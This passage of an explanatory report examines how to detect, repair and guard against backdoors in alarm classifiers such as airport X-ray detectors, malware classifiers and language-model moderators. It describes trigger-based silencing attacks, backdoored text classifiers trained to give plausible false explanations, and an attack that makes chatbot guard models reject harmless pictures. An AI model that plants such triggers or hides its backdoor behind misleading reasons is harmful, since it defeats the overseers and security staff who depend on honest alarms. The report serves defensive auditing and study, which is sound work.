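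However, the main test did not compare the two attacks fairly. Its vanishing trigger was 29 pixels wide and its ghost trigger only 15, and a smaller pattern may be easier to destroy. The other two triggers were 15 pixels wide for both attacks, and with them the difference was much less consistent. With the white patch, ghosts survived purification more often than vanishing attacks in three of the four settings. Restoring a lost detection may well be harder in general, but the choice of trigger affects the size of the difference and can reverse it.

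Purification takes about 15 seconds per picture on one graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 200 metres. At the airport, the auditor could instead run ODPure on stored images and look for weapons that appear only after purification. One card could process the million images from one year in about 174 days. But the repair model was trained on ordinary pictures and may redraw the details of an X-ray incorrectly, so the auditor should first test it on images of known weapons.

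### Asking a text classifier for its reasons

Some moderation systems use a language model that can explain each decision. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use these explanations to check incoming texts. The operator asks the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then calculates

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity)

Word overlap is the share of the summary's content words that also appear in the text. Clause similarity compares the summary with the text's most similar clause, giving more weight to distinctive words. If three of the summary's four content words come from the text, drift is at most 0.25. When a trigger determines the label, the summary often has little connection with the text, so drift is high. The operator uses 256 clean texts to set a threshold for each label, aiming to flag about 5% of clean texts.

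Liu and Zou tested the check on two language models with four types of backdoor. On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the backdoors worked on at least 98.7% of triggered comments without the check. With it, 1.3% to 1.9% of triggered comments got the attacker's label without being flagged. The check also flagged 2.5% to 3.7% of clean comments. ONION, an older method that looks for out-of-place words, let 80% to 97% of attacks through for two of the trigger types.

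The check may work less well for silenced alarms than these figures suggest. When a model labels a comment harmless, there is little in the comment to quote, and an accurate summary such as "no threats or insults" may share no words with it. If many clean comments have high drift for this reason, the threshold for "harmless" must also be high, which makes a trigger harder to detect. The check does not work on a classifier that returns only a label or score.

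The method also fails when the attacker has trained the model to give plausible reasons. In a test on news articles, its AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. Liu and Zou tried a longer check, in which the model quotes its evidence, then classifies the quotes, the rest of the article and separate passages. This raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but the check missed 46% to 63% of attacks when it flagged 10% of clean articles. It also still relies on the suspect model to judge its own evidence. Liu and Zou suggest human oversight or an independent verifier for such cases.

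### Repairing the model

Repair changes the model itself, so it adds no delay once finished. Repair methods are less developed for object detectors than for image classifiers. *BadDet+* notes that few papers propose effective ways to mitigate backdoors in detectors. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that many defences designed for classifiers work poorly or fail on detectors, and recommends combining input checks with cautious repair.

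The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on clean data. Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack still worked on more than half of people after fine-tuning. Pruning removes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. Another method from TrojAI, called SEAM, first trains the model on clean data with random labels, so that it forgets both the backdoor and its normal task. It then retrains the model on the normal task with correct labels.

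Reese and colleagues tested pruning and two alternatives on traffic-sign classifiers. Both alternatives compare the model's internal activations on each incoming picture with those on 300 reference pictures. One rejects suspicious pictures, and the other corrects the activations.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models on clean pictures | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
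| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The last column matters most to an operator who is unsure whether the model has a backdoor. Pruning left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%, so an airport that pruned its detector as a precaution could ruin a clean one. Correcting the activations did far less damage, but that method was trained on 288 other classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. The airport would have to build a similar collection of baggage detectors, as it would for a scanner that checks model weights.

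TrojAI judged repairs by a single score, called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a repaired alarm, because a repair that cut the airport detector's recall from 95% to 50% would hardly change its accuracy over a year's bags. An operator should instead report recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

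### PBP for malware classifiers

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, developed a repair method for malware classifiers that needs only a small set of clean data. It has four steps:

1. Train a new network on the clean data, and make the average and spread of its internal signals match those of the suspect model.
2. Find the parameters with the strongest training signal during this process, and treat them as likely parts of the backdoor.
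3. Add random noise to the suspect model's parameters.
4. Fine-tune the suspect model, but in every second round reverse the changes to the parameters from step 2.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on Windows malware classifiers containing Severi and colleagues' backdoor and on Android malware classifiers containing Yang and colleagues' backdoor, which protects one malware family. The table's ranges cover four poisoning levels, from 0.5% to 5% of the training data.

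| | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before repair | 98.8–99.4% | 82.9–99.9% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 99.5–99.9% | 81.5–100% |
| After PBP | 15.4–17.8% | 0.9–13.3% |
| Accuracy before repair | 98.9–99.0% | 98.5–98.6% |
| Accuracy after PBP | 96.4–96.6% | 96.6–96.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved almost nothing. PBP did much better, but the reduction to "almost 0%" claimed in the paper's summary is true only of some of the Android results. On Windows, about one triggered malware file in six still got through.

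The loss of accuracy came from extra false alarms. Half of the Windows test files were harmless, so if they account for the whole loss of about 2.5 points, the false-alarm rate rose by about five points. A company that scans a million harmless files would get around 50,000 more false alarms. On Android, 20 more rounds of ordinary training brought accuracy back to 97.5% to 98.2%, and attack success stayed below 9%.

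A model can be harder to repair when less of its training data was poisoned. One rival method reduced attack success on Android to 1.9% when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but left it at 81% when only 0.5% was.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that a clean Windows classifier missed almost 90% of the malware with the trigger. The trigger consists of feature values that strongly indicate a harmless file, so it can cause even an unpoisoned model to miss malware. PBP reduced the misses far below this level, so it did more than restore the clean model's behaviour. It made the classifier more likely to flag files in general, which fits the increase in false alarms.

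### Why a repaired model still needs guarding

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a way to remove a trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance. Repair can reduce the threat, but some of the weakness may remain. The researchers in these experiments could measure what was left because they knew the trigger, which the airport's auditor doesn't.

Scanning the repaired model again gives limited reassurance. ODSCAN, for example, flags a detector only if the patch it finds works on at least 60% of images. If repair reduced a trigger's success from 98% to 25%, the detector would pass the scan, but a smuggler could still use the trigger to hide about one gun in four. The auditor should test the repaired model on hazards with every trigger family in the specification, and repeat the acceptance test to see whether repair has lowered the model's ordinary recall.

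Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including input filters and continuous monitoring. They suggest that a fast check could screen everything and pass suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one. The airport could use a fast test on every bag and run ODPure only on the bags that test flags. ODPure would then never examine a bag whose trigger escaped the fast test, so the airport should also run it on a random sample of unflagged bags.

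### A second detector

A second detector from another vendor only has to find the gun, not recognise the trigger. Suppose the airport buys one with the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first, and opens a bag if either detector raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| | First detector alone | Either detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hazards missed | 5% | 0.25% |
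| Hazards with the first detector's trigger missed | 98% | 4.9% |
| False alarms per year | 20,000 | 39,600 |

The first row is too optimistic, because a gun that is hard to see will often fool both detectors. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

If the second detector misses 40% of the ordinary hazards that the first one misses, the pair misses 2% of all ordinary hazards. The figure for triggered hazards is more reliable. The first detector misses nearly all of these, easy or hard, so the second receives the normal mix of easy and hard cases and should miss about 5%, provided the trigger does not affect it.

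If the airport halted a bag only when both detectors flagged it, it would have far fewer false alarms, but a backdoor in either detector would be enough to silence the alarm. With three detectors and a majority vote, one backdoored detector could not silence the alarm if the other two flagged the bag, but the bag would pass if either of them missed it.

A second detector also provides a record of missed alarms, which normally leave none. When it finds a clearly visible gun that the first detector scored very low, the airport has a confirmed miss and the image that caused it. The auditor can then search that image for a trigger.

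### When independence fails

Detectors from two vendors could contain the same backdoor if both vendors adapted the same backdoored public model. Reese and colleagues point out that developers rely heavily on public data and pre-trained models, which no single organisation can fully check. Two malware classifiers could also learn the same backdoor from one open feed of files. The airport should therefore ask both vendors for provenance records and look for shared models, data suppliers and labelling companies.

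Detectors with no supplier in common can also have the same weakness. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a clean classifier missed almost 90% of the malware carrying the Windows trigger, so a similar classifier from another company could miss most of it too. In Severi and colleagues' decision-tree tests, by contrast, a clean model caught all the triggered malware, so a clean second classifier would have been a strong safeguard. A company cannot tell which case applies without testing the second classifier on triggered files.

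The airport can measure how often its detectors miss the same ordinary hazards. In a test with 500 hazards, each detector would miss about 25. If their errors were independent, the detectors would share one or two of these misses. Ten shared misses would mean the second detector fails on 40% of the hazards the first one misses. This test reveals shared blind spots but not a shared backdoor, because the test hazards are unlikely to contain the trigger. To look for a shared backdoor, the auditor has to add objects from each trigger family to images of weapons and run both detectors on the altered images.

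Equipment that measures something other than the classifier's input is harder to defeat with the same trigger. A swab test for explosive residue does not use the X-ray image, so an arrangement of metal buckles cannot silence it. But the swab test would not find a knife, so it would protect the airport against only some of the hazards a backdoor might hide.

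## Weighing missed alarms against false alarms

A second detector would reduce the airport's misses but nearly double its false alarms. To decide whether to buy one, the airport has to know how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss. Auditors face a similar choice, because they can miss a backdoor or wrongly report one.

### Expected cost

The usual method is to put a cost on each kind of error and add up a year's errors:

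expected cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

The baggage detector has about 5 ordinary misses and 20,000 false alarms a year, so the misses do more total harm only if one miss is worse than 4,000 false alarms. If staff need five minutes to search a bag, 4,000 false alarms take up about 330 hours of their time. Missing a forgotten pocketknife is probably less harmful than losing those hours, while missing a bomb is far worse.

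The airport's decision should depend on the errors it would add or remove, not on these totals. The second detector would add 19,600 false alarms a year. If it missed 40% of the ordinary hazards that the first one misses, it would prevent three misses, adding about 6,500 false alarms for each. An airport that considered a miss as bad as 5,000 false alarms would not buy the second detector to catch ordinary hazards, even if its current misses did more total harm than its false alarms.

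### Why natural frequency is the wrong weight

The same method gives a misleading answer for backdoors if the airport counts only accidental triggers. A silencing backdoor would then add about 0.001 misses a year, and a false-alarm backdoor about 10 false alarms a year. If one miss counts as much as 5,000 false alarms, the false-alarm backdoor would seem twice as harmful.

The attacker decides which bag carries the trigger, on what day, and what else is in the bag, so it is a mistake to treat the trigger as a chance event. The table compares a smuggler who knows the trigger with one who doesn't, assuming the detector is the only check and its errors are independent.

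| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one bag gets through | 5% | 98% |
| Chance that three bags all get through | 0.01% | 94% |
| Average number of bags through before the first is stopped | 0.05 | 49 |

A smuggler with such good odds may also send more bags than one who expects to be caught.

A better estimate of the extra misses per year is

chance of a backdoor × bags the attacker sends × (98% − 5%)

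With a 1% chance of a backdoor and three bags a year, this gives 0.028 extra misses, compared with 5 ordinary ones. The backdoor would matter as much as all the ordinary misses only if one of the attacker's bags did about 180 times as much harm as an average ordinary miss. That is plausible if most ordinary misses are pocketknives and the attacker has a bomb, but not if the attacker also smuggles knives. The case for guarding against a backdoor therefore depends much more on how bad the worst miss could be than on the expected number of misses.

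Attackers can choose when to use a false-alarm backdoor too. The airport normally has about 55 false alarms a day, and an attacker who attached the trigger to 500 bags in one morning could halt a checkpoint. But staff would open those bags and could soon notice what they had in common.

### Dangerous and safe failures

Engineers who design emergency valves and smoke detectors already treat the two kinds of error differently. Their main international standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, which concerns whether a protective system acts when needed. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, explains the failure categories in this standard and in IEC 61511, its version for the process industry. A dangerous failure prevents or impedes the safety action, and a safe failure triggers it unnecessarily. Either kind can be detected, because it is immediately apparent or diagnostics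 find it, or can stay hidden.

| Category | Example with an alarm classifier |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, detected | The baggage detector crashes and shows an error message |
| Dangerous, undetected | The detector seems to work normally but misses a gun |
| Safe, detected | The alarm sounds, and staff find nothing in the bag |
| Safe, undetected | A filter deletes a harmless message that nobody reviews |

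A silenced alarm belongs in the second row. Lundteigen considers undetected dangerous failures the most important category in reliability calculations because they leave a system unprotected the longest. Safe failures get less attention because they mostly cost money, although an unplanned shutdown and restart of a large plant can also create risks.

Whether an error is safe or dangerous depends on how the operator uses the device. A valve that fails to close is dangerous if closing is the safety action, but not if opening is. A face-recognition model that reports a false match causes a false alarm at a watch-list camera but lets a stranger in at a locked door. A vendor can't label an error "safe" without knowing where the buyer will install the model.

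Engineers try to move failures out of the undetected dangerous category by adding diagnostics or by changing the design so that a fault triggers the safety action. For example, a relay can be designed to shut down the plant when the relay loses power. The airport could similarly make its conveyor stop whenever the detector stops responding. This would handle a crash but not a backdoor, because a backdoored detector keeps responding. A second detector is more useful, since a disagreement between the two can reveal a miss.

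### The formula for hidden failures

Functional safety also has a formula for the risk from hidden failures. Suppose that a device develops them at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. A proof test every τ hours finds any failure, and a technician repairs it. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average of λt over the time between two tests:

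PFD = (1/τ) × ∫ λt dt, from 0 to τ = λτ/2

A device that fails once per million hours and has a test every year, or every 8,760 hours, has a PFD of

0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

It would fail to act about once in every 230 emergencies. The 2 in the formula is there because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests and so stays hidden for half the interval.

IEC 61508 groups such results into four safety integrity levels. The lowest level allows a PFD of up to 0.1, and 0.0044 falls in the second level. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, restricts the formula to systems that have to act no more than once a year. The airport's detector has to act about 100 times a year, so the formula would not suit it even without a backdoor. For systems that have to act more often, IEC 61508 uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

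### Why the formula does not cover a backdoor

The rate λ describes random failures, such as those due to wear or corrosion. A backdoor is already there when the detector arrives, and its effect does not depend on the detector's age. In the standard's terms, it causes systematic failures, which come from an existing fault, occur whenever certain conditions are met, and stop only when someone removes the fault. Lundteigen's example is a misplaced smoke detector, which may never detect smoke although nothing in it is broken. Engineers often include systematic failures in λ anyway, because in practice they recur irregularly. This does not work for a backdoor, because an attacker decides how often it acts.

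The formula also assumes that the proof test finds every hidden failure. In *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) call this too optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test is often impractical or dangerous. Lundteigen gives the example of a plant that can test its shutdown valves one by one but not all together. If the valves share a hydraulic supply that is too weak to close them all at once, each valve will still pass its test.

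If a test finds only a share c of hidden failures, and the rest remain until the operator replaces the device after T hours, the formula becomes

PFD ≈ c × λτ/2 + (1 − c) × λT/2

With c at 90% and a replacement every ten years, the PFD in the example almost doubles, from 0.0044 to 0.0083. For a backdoor, c is zero unless the test includes the trigger. Monthly tests without the trigger would lower the calculated PFD to about 0.0004, but none of them would detect the backdoor.

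A spare device can also give false reassurance. If either of two independent devices can take the safety action, the PFD is (λτ)²/3, or 0.000026, about 170 times lower than for one device. But some failures have a common cause that disables both devices. If 5% of failures are of this kind, the PFD rises to 0.00024, with about nine-tenths of it due to common causes. Two copies of the same backdoored detector respond to the same trigger, so 100% of the failures it causes are shared, and the second copy adds no protection against them.

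### When false alarms do harm

Calling false alarms "safe" understates the harm they can do. At the airport, only about one alarm in 210 is real. People tend to take an alarm less seriously when it is usually false, and this tendency, called alarm fatigue, can lead them to miss real hazards.

The airport finds a hazard only if the detector raises the alarm and staff then find the item:

share of hazards found = recall × share that staff find after an alarm

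Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 95% to 97%, but the extra false alarms make staff less careful, so that they find 96% of the hazards in flagged bags instead of 99%. The share of all hazards found then falls from 94.1% to 93.1%, and the more sensitive detector would make the airport less safe.

Some experiments suggest that this effect is real. People overlook more targets when targets are rare, as they are among the airport's flagged bags, and students in an experiment by Lyell and colleagues did worse with misleading alerts than with no software. But neither experiment measured how people respond after months of false alarms, so neither shows how large the effect would be at an airport. The airport could measure this by adding images of weapons to the scans of some flagged bags and counting how many the staff find.

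False alarms are more directly dangerous when a machine acts on them without a person intervening. In phantom braking, for example, a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Chan and colleagues describe how a trigger on a motorway could make a detector report a nonexistent person, causing a self-driving car to brake and have an accident. They also suggest that a single trigger could make the detector label everything in view as a person. These scenarios are hypothetical because the team tested detectors on photographs, not in cars. In those tests, though, it was easier to make a detector report a nonexistent person than to make it miss a real one.

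Unnecessary braking is a safe failure under the definitions in IEC 61508, because braking is the safety action. But if a lorry is close behind, unnecessary braking may be as dangerous as missing a pedestrian. An auditor should therefore check what happens after each kind of error rather than assume that a false alarm is harmless.

### An attack that makes guard models reject safe pictures

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) showed that an attacker can deliberately cause false alarms in guard models that check pictures and text before a chatbot receives them. The attacker alters a harmless picture, such as a landscape or a pet photo, in ways people cannot see, and posts it online. Other people download the picture and use it in ordinary requests, which the guard model classes as unsafe and blocks.

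The attacker does not know what text people will send with the picture. Earlier methods either tuned the picture to a fixed set of sample requests or made it look to the model like one unsafe picture, and both tended to fail when the text changed. Shi and colleagues instead made the model's internal representation of the picture resemble those of many different unsafe pictures. Guard models often reject a strongly unsafe picture whatever text comes with it, so the altered picture still triggers rejections when the text changes.

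The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time in tests on four guard models with simulated users. It could also steer a model towards flagging a particular harm category, such as violence or sexual content.

The altered pictures are adversarial examples, not backdoor triggers. The attacker needs the model's parameters, which are public for only some guard models. Shi and colleagues measured how many requests the models rejected. They argue that users would lose trust and might switch the guard off, but did not test this. If an operator did so, every harmful request would get through, so a false-alarm attack could do as much damage as a silencing one.

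The way the pictures spread also matters for backdoors. A smuggler has to put a silencing trigger on their own bag, but someone who wanted to disrupt an airport could put a false-alarm trigger on a free luggage tag and let other travellers carry it. Staff who questioned the owners of the flagged bags would learn little about the attacker.

### The auditor's own errors

A scanner is a kind of alarm that can miss a backdoor or flag a clean model, and its results mean little without an estimate of how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1% of baggage detectors have a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 detectors, 100 have a backdoor and 9,900 are clean, so the scanner wrongly flags 495.

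| | Scanner catches 90% | Scanner catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored detectors flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Backdoored detectors cleared | 10 | 50 |
| Clean detectors flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Clean detectors cleared | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance of a backdoor after a clear scan | 0.11% | 0.53% |
| Chance of a backdoor after a flag | 15% | 9% |

The chance of a backdoor after a clear scan comes from Bayes' rule:

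P(backdoor | clear) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance of a backdoor before the scan (the prior), s is the share of backdoors the scanner catches, and f is the share of clean models it flags.

Both results look reassuring mainly because the prior was already low. Even with a scanner that caught nothing, the risk would be about 1%. The better scanner reduces the risk to about a ninth of its original level, and the weaker one only to about half. In the tests on disappearance backdoors, scanners caught anywhere from none to nearly all of them, depending on the scanner and the detectors, so the auditor cannot assume a 90% catch rate.

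The prior matters just as much, and nobody has measured it.

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After a clear scan (catches 90%) | After a clear scan (catches 50%) | After a flag (catches 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.53% | 15% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 67% |

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes three real cases of poisoning. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let their later messages through. Others submitted variants of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, to make classifiers mislabel that family.

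The attack on Gmail was an attempt to silence an alarm, though none of these cases involved a known hidden trigger. All three models kept learning from material that outsiders could supply. An auditor should therefore assign a higher prior probability of a backdoor to a malware classifier that retrains on public submissions than to a detector whose vendor trained it once on its own images. If the vendor is the suspect, this comparison does not help the auditor judge the vendor's honesty.

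A 0.53% chance of a backdoor also differs from a 0.53% failure rate. A detector that randomly misses 0.53% of threats would stop nearly all of a smuggler's bags. A detector with a 0.53% chance of a backdoor either lets nearly all triggered bags through or works normally, and repeating the same scan would not show which.

A different scanner can help if it catches backdoors the first one misses. Suppose the auditor uses both scanners in the table and clears a detector only if neither flags it. If their errors are independent, the risk after two clear scans is 0.06%, but the auditor will flag almost 10% of clean detectors. If the second scanner misses every backdoor the first one misses, the risk stays at about 0.11% despite the extra false flags.

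Vendors will complain when a clean detector fails the scan, but not when a backdoor goes unnoticed. An auditor who relies on complaints will therefore hear only about false flags, and may make the scanner less sensitive as a result. Auditors can measure both errors better by scanning models they have trained themselves, some with a planted backdoor and some without.

### What EU law and the NIST taxonomy cover

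*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The article does not mention backdoors, but poisoned data and poisoned components are common ways to plant them.

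Article 15 does not distinguish missed alarms from false ones. It requires vendors to state the system's accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions, but does not require recall to be one of them. The vendor of a baggage-screening detector might therefore report 98% accuracy and omit recall. The article also directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could require separate figures for the two kinds of error.

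The article's general cybersecurity duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system. A dishonest data supplier fits this description more easily than a dishonest vendor, who is responsible for meeting the duty. The airport suspects its vendor, so it should not treat the vendor's statement of compliance as evidence that there is no backdoor.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Systems already on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

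The regulation left the wording of Article 15 alone but changed how it applies:

- An AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety now counts as a safety component. The test is the danger, so it can cover a car that brakes for nothing as well as one that misses a pedestrian.
- Systems that meet certain conditions in Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of digital products, count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. An auditor should check what evidence about poisoning lies behind such a claim.
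- For AI safety components in civil aviation, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules. An airport should therefore find out which rules apply to its detector before it relies on Article 15.

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's aim: to make a system unusable (availability), to make it give the wrong answers the attacker wants (integrity), or to extract private information (privacy). Backdoors come under integrity whether they silence alarms or cause false ones. The availability category also includes both kinds of error, with examples such as a spam filter that began to block legitimate mail and industrial detectors that learned to ignore real attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that security classifiers need very low rates of both errors, but make no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because this depends on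 the application.

Functional safety distinguishes missed alarms from false alarms, but only for accidental failures. Article 15 and the NIST taxonomy cover deliberate attacks without making that distinction. An auditor can combine the two approaches by recording, for each attack in the taxonomy, whether it silences the alarm, causes false alarms, or both.

### Reporting each direction separately

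Tests of guard models show that a combined score can hide a high rate of missed alarms. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models on 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones. The LlamaGuard models allowed 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones.

Their poor recall lowered their accuracy in this test because most of the prompts were harmful. In normal use, most prompts are harmless. If 1% were harmful, a model that caught 4.5% of those and allowed 99% of the rest would be 98% accurate, even though it missed more than 95% of the harmful prompts. Many of the harmful prompts in this test were deliberate attempts to get around a filter, so these models may do better on plainer ones.

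Young also found that the model with the highest overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard, scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on 145 new ones. All but ten of the new prompts were harmful, so most of the drop must come from missed alarms. Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in the model's training data. An auditor should therefore measure recall on new hazards as well as those in a well-known test set.

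For the airport, a report that keeps the two errors apart might look like this:

| | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | 25 of 500 hazards | 190 of 9,500 harmless bags |
| By group | Misses for handguns, knives and explosives | False alarms for each of these labels |
| Suspected triggers | Hazards missed with and without each trigger | Harmless bags flagged with and without each trigger |
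| Scanner's catch rate | Measured on planted backdoors that hide objects | Measured on planted backdoors that add objects |
| Consequence | What an undetected item could do | What staff or machines do after the alarm |

The scanner needs a separate catch rate for each direction because, like MIA, it may catch many disappearance backdoors and no insertion backdoors.

### When to refuse approval

The auditor should refuse approval if an object that a smuggler could carry reliably silences the alarm, whether or not someone planted the weakness. The vendor can then repair the detector and resubmit it, or the airport can add an independent check that finds the same hazards.

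A trigger that only causes false alarms does not always justify rejecting the detector. If staff check each alarm and can cope with a sudden increase, the auditor can approve the detector on condition that staff watch for the trigger. If the alarm automatically brakes a car or shuts down a plant, the auditor should treat the trigger as seriously as one that silences the alarm.

When the only evidence is a scan, the decision depends on the costs. Let R be the harm from approving a backdoored detector divided by the harm from refusing a clean one, and let P be the chance of a backdoor. Refusal has the lower expected cost if

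R > (1 − P) / P

With the same 1% prior and 5% false-flag rate, this gives the following limits.

| Evidence | Chance of a backdoor | Refuse if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| Flag from a scanner that catches 90% | 15% | 5.5 |
| Flag from a scanner that catches 50% | 9% | 10 |
| No scan | 1% | 99 |
| Clear scan from a scanner that catches 50% | 0.53% | 190 |
| Clear scan from a scanner that catches 90% | 0.11% | 940 |

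The better scanner can change the auditor's decision only if R is between 5.5 and 940. Below that range, the auditor would approve the detector even after a flag, and above it, the auditor would reject the detector even after a clear scan. If a single missed bomb could destroy an aircraft, R may well be above 940. In that case, the airport should not use the detector as its only protection against explosives, even after a clear scan.

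Refusing the detector can also lead to missed alarms. Without it, the airport might go back to human screeners. If they caught 88% of prohibited items, as the screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study did with projected ones, ordinary misses would rise from 5 to 12 a year. The auditor has to count these seven extra misses as part of the harm from refusing a clean detector. Using the detector alongside the screeners may be safer than either approving it as a replacement or rejecting it.

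If the vendor provides neither the parameters nor the training data, the auditor cannot run most of the scans, and the chance of a backdoor stays close to the prior. The auditor can still test the detector with suspected triggers. But if R is above 99 and the airport has no independent check, the auditor should refuse approval until the vendor gives access, because only the vendor can resolve the uncertainty.
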